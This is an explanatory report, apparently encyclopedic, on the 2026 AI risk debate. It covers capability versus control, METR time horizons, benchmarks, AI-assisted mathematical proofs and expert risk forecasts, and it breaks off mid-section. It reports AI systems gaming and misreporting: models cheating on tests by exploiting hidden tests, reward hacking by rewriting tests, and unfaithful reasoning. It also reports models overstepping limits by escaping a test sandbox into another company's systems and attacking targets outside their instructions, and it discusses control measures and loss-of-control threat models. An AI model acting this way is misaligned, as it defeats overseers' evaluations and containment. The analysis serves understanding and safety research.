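# The AI Risk Debate at the End of 2026: Agreement on Capability, Dispute over Control

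## What "capability", "control" and the gap between them mean

In the AI risk debate, researchers, developers and governments disagree about how much harm advanced AI could do and how well people can prevent it. By the end of 2026, much of the debate is about the claim that AI systems are gaining power faster than people are gaining the means to control them. The claim mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models and increasingly run them as agents, which plan, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

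Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some of the people who work on the models accept the claim. Others reject it or doubt that anyone could measure it. Part of the problem is vocabulary. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), much of the literature on losing control of AI describes how it might happen and how to prevent it without defining control.

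### Capability

A capability is something an AI system can do when it tries, given its tools and permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because a model that can write the command to delete a database cannot delete one unless other software runs the command and the model's credentials allow it.

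For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, usually assesses the complete deployed system: the model, the software that carries out its proposals, its memory, tools and credentials, and its surroundings. The same model can be nearly harmless as a customer-service chatbot and much harder to contain as an agent with a cloud-computing account. A system with read-only access to a database cannot change it directly, but it can still do harm through a person who acts on its output.

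Capability also differs from propensity, the tendency of a system to use an ability in a given way. Suppose a tester tells a model to copy itself to another server, and it succeeds. The test shows that the model can do this under those conditions but reveals little about whether it would do so unasked. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies and concentrates on capabilities, partly because research on propensities remains sparse. Evidence of propensity is therefore harder to find than evidence of capability, though the debate often requires it.

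### Control, safeguards and alignment

Control is the ability of developers and institutions, using technical safeguards, to understand, limit, monitor and stop what an AI system does. A safeguard is a protective measure, such as a limit on permissions, a program that monitors an agent's actions, or a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a system can reach). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes control in engineering terms, as a feedback loop in which people or software monitor the system and intervene to keep it behaving as desired even when conditions change.

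An AI system can have a human supervisor and still not be under control. Sienicki and Sienicki say a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to step in and a means of changing the outcome. Someone who must approve hundreds of agent actions an hour has the authority but probably not the time, so the approval becomes a formality. Tighter permissions can help more than a second reviewer would, because they reduce the number of actions that need judgement.

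Control is also different from obedience. Uuk and colleagues draw on a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which ranges from systems that follow orders literally to systems that act without commands, on their own view of what people would approve. Systems in between interpret commands using common sense or a model of the speaker's intentions. Literal obedience can do damage because people rarely say everything they mean. Giving a system more latitude reduces such mistakes but makes its behaviour harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which falls far short of machines running the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* separates losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to shape the world in desired ways, and notes that writers often imply that the first leads to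 the second without showing how.

Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Those two groups can want different things. A model that refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to is aligned with the developer but less controllable by the user. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system perfectly aligned with its developer stays under the developer's control, but that such alignment isn't necessary for control, because strong enough safety measures might keep an unaligned system in check. They add that how strong those measures must be depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would suffice for a highly capable one.

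*AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026), a position paper, treats alignment and controllability as complementary. Alignment concerns whether a system tends to act on the intended values. Controllability becomes critical when alignment is imperfect or uncertain, or when the conditions of use strain it. The paper also identifies a weakness in common guardrails, which inspect one prompt, response or proposed action at a time. An agent can pass every check and still reach an outcome it should not, because no check covers the whole course of its work.

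"AI control" is also the name of a narrower research programme on managing models that may be misaligned. Its methods include monitoring models' reasoning, making safeguards harder to subvert, and building a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Bengio and colleagues call the field nascent. Progress in it adds to control in the wide sense, as do better alignment, better security and a regulator with the power to halt a deployment. This report uses "control" in the wide sense throughout.

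### Obeying a bad user and exceeding instructions

A model can be dangerous because it does what someone tells it to do or because it does something nobody told it to do. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, points out that danger and misalignment can occur separately. A model that helps a criminal write malicious software is dangerous but behaves as its user intends. A model that ignores a formatting rule while trying to be helpful is slightly misaligned but harms nobody.

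The remedies differ too. A developer can counter criminal misuse by screening customers, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or withholding its most hazardous functions from the public. These measures don't restrain an agent that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest employer. The useful measures there are narrow permissions, monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent. As Bengio and colleagues note, someone could also deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, and then both sets of measures matter.

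Both dangers were present in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test had found a way out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The hacking skill was a capability that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and the developers had not intended the models to use it on an outside company.

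### How training can produce unwanted behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding attempts that score well. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, from an AI judge, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever scored well.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes. It is possible because the score is only a proxy for what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimisation that raises the training reward while performance on the true objective gets worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

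A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Writing out the steps can improve accuracy on complex tasks, and it lets developers search the text for signs of rule-breaking. But the text may not show how the model actually reached its answer, because training that rewards only the final answer can score a guess with invented reasoning as highly as a sound derivation.

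### The gap as a subtraction

The capability-control gap is the shortfall between the control that a system's capabilities call for and the control that exists. Sienicki and Sienicki put it in symbols. C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The gap is the difference between them:

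G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The subtraction makes sense only if both terms share a unit. C_AI therefore has to express the demands that capability places on safeguards, since a raw test score has nothing in common with the quality of a monitor. Given such a unit, the gap widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second:

dG/dt > 0 when dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt

Between two successive versions of a system, the gap changes by ΔG = ΔC_AI − ΔC_control. These equations are only arithmetic and give no reason to think that capability is outpacing control, which would have to be measured.

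The definition leaves open whether the gap is growing, though some writers define it as growing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Control Deficit* (2026), a preprint from the Billypod Education Foundation, defines the gap as the "widening mismatch" between capability growth and control capacity, which makes a narrowing gap a contradiction in terms. Its reason for expecting the gap to widen is that capability grows with computing power and data, while control depends on slower things such as understanding and institutional change. That may be right, but it is a hypothesis and should not be part of the definition.

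Two examples with invented numbers show why the size of the gap, its direction and the adequacy of control must be assessed separately. In both, the threshold for adequate control is a gap of zero, so a negative gap means that control exceeds what the system demands.

| Invented example | Demands of capability | Control | Gap | Is control adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, step 1 | 40 | 50 | −10 | Yes |
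| First, step 2 | 60 | 65 | −5 | Yes |
| First, step 3 | 80 | 75 | +5 | No |
| Second, step 1 | 60 | 40 | +20 | No |
| Second, step 2 | 70 | 55 | +15 | No |

In the first example, control improves by 15 points and then by 10, while the demands on it rise by 20 each time. The gap widens throughout, but control is adequate until the last step. At step 2, a critic who warns that safety work is falling behind and a developer who replies that the current system is safe are both correct, because the critic is describing the trend and the developer is describing the current system. The developer's claim is no longer true at step 3.

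In the second example, by contrast, control rises by 15 points and the demands rise by 10, so the gap narrows from 20 to 15. The system is still inadequately controlled at both steps. A laboratory in this position could truthfully report that its safeguards were improving faster than its models, but deploying the system would still be unwise.

Capability and control also affect each other. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence suggesting that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. If so, a gain in capability can require more control and weaken an existing safeguard at the same time. Gains in capability can also help with control, since developers can use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

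### What the notation cannot do

Capability and control have no common scale, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. Converting two unrelated indices to a range from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable, and the choice of scale affects both the size of the gap and its apparent direction. In the first example, multiplying every control figure by 1.5, as another choice of units might, changes the gap to −35, −37.5 and −32.5. The gap now narrows between steps 1 and 2, though nothing about the system has changed. Researchers have candidate measures for parts of the comparison, but until someone justifies a shared unit, G(t) is shorthand for the question of how capability compares with control.

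A single score can also hide a failed safeguard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deployment needs at least 70 points on each of three protections: a filter against malicious requests, a monitor and network isolation. They score 95, 90 and 40. The average is 75, above the minimum, but an agent could still escape through a hole in the network isolation, and the filter would not stop it. Safeguards do sometimes compensate for one another, as when restricted access leaves a monitor with less to watch, but this depends on the route to harm. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore favour separate requirements for separate failures over one total.

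A positive gap means that control is deficient, but neither the gap nor its rate of growth is a probability of catastrophe. For disaster to follow, a system or a person would have to take a harmful action that the controls fail to stop, the harm would have to spread, and attempts to interrupt it would have to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat recovery after a catastrophe separately from preventive control. It is therefore consistent to think that the gap is widening but the chance of catastrophe is very low, or that the gap is stable but the chance is high.

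Control can decrease even when capability does not change. If a safeguard is based on tests that left out the tools or permissions a system has in real use, the developer has less control than it believes. Incomplete testing makes any estimate of C_control less certain, but it does not prove that the system has a dangerous ability the tests missed.

### Control lag

Systems and their safeguards change on different timetables. Sienicki and Sienicki call the mismatch control lag and write it as

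τ_capability < τ_response

where τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to a deployed system, and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Suppose a company updates an agent every four weeks and needs ten weeks to test each version and revise its safeguards. When the work on the first version is finished, two newer versions have already gone into use. A consequential change need not involve a new model, either: connecting an existing one to a payment system or giving it a longer memory can make earlier tests out of date.

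An engineer can withdraw a permission in minutes, but building a new evaluation takes longer, and getting several companies or governments to agree on a new rule takes longer still. How long control lags behind a given change therefore depends on which safeguard that change requires.

Lag alone does not show that the gap is widening. Existing restrictions may still be enough for an agent that gains a new skill but has no network access, and a company can hold back each update until its safeguards are ready. Many trivial changes may matter less than one large one. The danger comes when developers repeatedly deploy consequential changes before they can assess or constrain the effects. Finding out whether this is happening requires looking at what a particular company changed, when it tested the change and when it gave the system access.

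## What experts agree AI systems can do, and why the argument moved to control

Capability is easier to measure than control, and researchers agree more about it. Few people who follow the field now dispute that frontier models can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person hours, find serious security flaws, and help prove new theorems. Critics argue about what these results imply for ordinary work and the future.

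### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, and times or estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which in its usual form is

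P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β). With an invented β of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so the two figures can give very different impressions of the same model.

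In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows four of those results, plus METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
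| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In the January data, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of period matters because doubling every 196 days means less than fourfold growth in a year, while doubling every 89 days means about seventeenfold growth.

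The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions steepened the trend. Only 31 tasks in the larger suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

This shortage of long tasks explains the wide interval for Opus 4.6. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR with little basis for setting an upper limit. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. The long-run growth is much less doubtful, because even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is about ninety times the estimate for GPT-4.

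The pace also surprised people who forecast it for a living. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the leading model's horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. On 5 March, when Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

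### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested before release in June 2026, ranges from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model included an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same agent software.

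A hypothetical example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves 6 properly, passes 8 by cheating and fails the other 6. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the 50% horizon is below 16 hours. If every pass counts, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. Excluding the 8 disputed runs leaves 6 successes in 12, or 50%. Because the suite has few longer tasks to constrain the fitted curve, a high success rate at 16 hours can also push the estimated horizon far beyond the length of any task METR has tested.

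Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. But finding an exploit takes skill, and that skill matters when developers try to confine an agent. METR added that its prompts may have influenced how often the model cheated. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication, which makes the account less independent.

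*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results METR published in November from a harder set of tests. The tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

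The likely reason is how AI systems are trained. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show or may never be clearly defined.

### Other benchmarks and cybersecurity

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra's mathematics score of 170 is a record, but it trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167, despite its higher overall score.

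Some tests are no longer informative because models now score close to the maximum. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of the original set when Epoch launched it in July 2025. OpenAI claimed 98% when it announced its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, gave the figure as 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

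OpenAI also claimed that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles operate. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed that Astra reached that score when it ran in software with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. With the foundation's standard software, Astra scored 62.7%.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench. Outside tests are stronger evidence than a company's own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The targets were outside the model's instructions, so the test is evidence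 about control as well as capability.

There is evidence from real software too. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems speeding up the development of their successors.) In early December the US government and companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, treated this as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody had planned for, but put off a full account until the facts were clearer.

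### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Mathematics is unusual in that outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that helped find it. The most important case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros describe how prime numbers are distributed.

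In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line with real part 1/2. Claude raised the proven minimum share on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. An employee who is not a mathematician had asked it to try to prove the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

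On 20 November one of those Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, released a full proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude over about six weeks. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics, certified it the next day.

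A computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so the checkers had to confirm which theorem Alpöge had proved as well as whether the proof was valid. Two independent tools matched his theorem to the library's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Separate programs then validated the proof, which was about 17 million lines long. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified it on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the generalised version, for a wider family of functions, that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

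Mathematicians are confident that the proof is correct, but James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said that nobody fully understands it. Alpöge admits that some of the mathematics is beyond him. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. The shorter version may be easier to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

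The proof does not show that Claude could have done this alone. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made the technical advances he could not. Outsiders cannot repeat the discovery because Anthropic has not released the model.

OpenAI's mathematical results have had less outside confirmation. In September the company announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries another Clay prize. Mathematicians told AFP that the proof appears correct, but they had not fully vetted it. The effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, according to a Guardian report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Credit is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and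 Alpöge had been following, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* notes that confirming all the results could take some time. OpenAI says its mathematical breakthroughs began with a model that had a log-perplexity (average error in predicting text) of about 0.76, but outsiders cannot check that claim.

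### Where agreement stops

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails half the time at tasks of that length, and few employers would accept that from a person. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, raised objections of this kind in spring 2025 in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to rating their difficulty by how long they take a person. He thought it absurd to infer from the graph that AI would soon handle most messy intellectual work lasting over an hour, when models still made mistakes counting the letters in a word.

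Witkin makes a more detailed case in *Against the METR graph*. METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could score, involved no other agents, and rarely punished a mistake. Ordinary work often has none of these features. Witkin also argues that METR took its human completion times from a small and biased sample of its peers. METR had acknowledged that its tasks were unrealistic, and its November tests were partly a response to that problem. The poor results on judgement suggest that the critics were right about the tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI claims, welcomed the broader tests and said the results did not surprise him.

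Data from real work give some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are large, but the October rates still put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two to four hours at best, well below the figures from METR's tests. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

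In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam draws the sceptical conclusion. He calls current AI impressive but argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that forecasters have extrapolated from them too freely. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so his case is weakest for Anthropic, where METR reports the fastest progress.

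Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, went further in September 2026, maintaining that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The Riemann proof is compatible with his view, because a model could surpass every mathematician and still lack abilities that most people have. Even if LeCun is right, a system can hack well enough to be dangerous without matching people at everything else.

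Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. If one person held both views, they would imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

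The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a major milestone much sooner. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress among them, had earlier given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

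Both forecasts could in principle be right, because AI could automate AI research before it could do every office job. The disagreement is over how quickly the first would lead to the second. The surveys also took place at different times. The AI Futures forecast responded to METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mainly with help from its own models. The institute's panel had not seen that estimate.

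That is a weak basis for a precise date. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimates about 1.4 from the published test scores. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The forecasters wrote their post in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

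### Why the argument moved to control

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs at least two premises: AI systems will be capable of causing one, and people will fail to control those systems. Sceptics need to reject only one premise. For many years they often rejected the first, so they didn't have to show that control would work. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In May 2024 LeCun replied to calls for urgent work on controlling systems much smarter than people by saying that researchers had no hint yet of how to design one smarter than a house cat.

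That reply is harder to make about a model that can break into computer networks. Someone who accepts that the model can do this has to argue that safeguards will hold, or that their failure would not be catastrophic. The arrival of a dangerous capability can also raise a person's estimate of the danger, even if their view of safeguards stays the same. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the capability will arrive and, if it does, a 20% chance that control will fail. The chance of both is 2%. Once the capability has arrived, the chance that control will fail is still 20%, so the overall risk rises from 2% to 20%.

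An AI agent that succeeds one time in ten is too unreliable for most jobs, but it can still be dangerous because an attacker can let it try again. If attempts are independent and failures don't prevent further attempts, 20 attempts give about an 88% chance of at least one success. Defenders can lower those odds with controls that detect early attempts or limit how many an agent can make.

Several people changed their assessments during 2026. Cotra revised hers in March, and in November the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong to expect AI to speed up AI research so little. Rodriguez also cites the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who tested METR's finding against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Mills reports that employees inside the companies now argue about whether the control problem is fixable and whether to train stronger models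 at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

These examples do not show that sceptics have changed their minds in large numbers. Cotra and Greenblatt took the risks seriously long before 2026. Mother Jones describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small circle that includes Cotra and her husband, Paul Christiano, another prominent voice. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent forecasters would be. The magazine reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds but stresses that many of the premises remain in dispute.

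Some prominent critics still dispute how capable AI is or will soon become. Marcus disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and LeCun rejects the idea that models of this kind will reach AGI. Naam accepts many of the claims about what current models can do, but not the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. All three could doubt that AI will soon surpass human ability in general and still think, without contradiction, that today's agents need tighter permissions.

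## How far experts differ on the size of the risk

Experts who agree about what AI can do may disagree about how dangerous it is. To separate the two questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in May and June 2026 to assume a given level of progress and then estimate the risk. Several other surveys offer indirect evidence.

### Risk estimates for slow and rapid progress

The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. The panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also included members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

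The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for two levels of AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. For each level, forecasters estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers.

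| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert's estimate rises with capability. It is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. But even if machines can match the best humans at everything by 2030, the median expert thinks there is a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century. They may be confident that AI can be controlled, or they may just think it is hard to kill 800 million people.

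The scenarios specify AI capability only up to 2030. Someone who assumes slow progress until then may still expect rapid progress in the 2040s, which would raise their estimate for 2100. The definition of catastrophe also counts only deaths, so it would exclude a case where AI systems took over every government and nearly everyone survived.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective measures first.

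### The spread behind the medians

A median does not show how much people disagree. If five people out of eleven put the risk at 0.1%, one puts it at 10% and five put it at 60%, the median is 10%, the same as if all eleven had said 10%. The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives medians for the catastrophe question but not the range of answers, so it does not show whether experts agree about the risk when they assume the same progress.

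Older forecasts suggest that experts probably don't agree on the size of the risk. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Apart from two outliers, the experts' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Among the superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Participants argued in teams and could earn money for being persuasive, but few changed their minds.

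Different expectations about capability could account for some of this spread, but probably not most of it. Suppose everyone accepts the ninth wave's medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, progress must be either slow or rapid. If p is a person's estimate of the chance of rapid progress, their overall estimate of the risk is

P(catastrophe) = p × 10% + (1 − p) × 2%

Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance estimates the risk at 2.8%, and someone who thinks it has a 90% chance estimates it at 9.2%. Changing only the chance of rapid progress can't move the estimate below 2% or above 10%. People whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred must therefore also disagree about how dangerous a given level of capability would be, or about what happens after 2030.

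The panel has no usable figure for p. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will not be rapid could still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". After critics objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report.

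A survey of AI safety leaders also suggests that expectations about capability explain only part of the disagreement. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that in a linear model the expected date of AGI accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, a correlation this weak could also be due to chance.

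Forecasting records do not show which experts to believe. The institute later checked how experts in its 2022 tournament had done on short-term questions, and found no meaningful relationship between their accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Experts also differ widely on narrower questions. In a 2025 survey that the review cites, a quarter of experts thought AI had at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so Claude's part in proving it suggests that the more skeptical quarter underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about who is right on catastrophe.

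### What opponents think they disagree about

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

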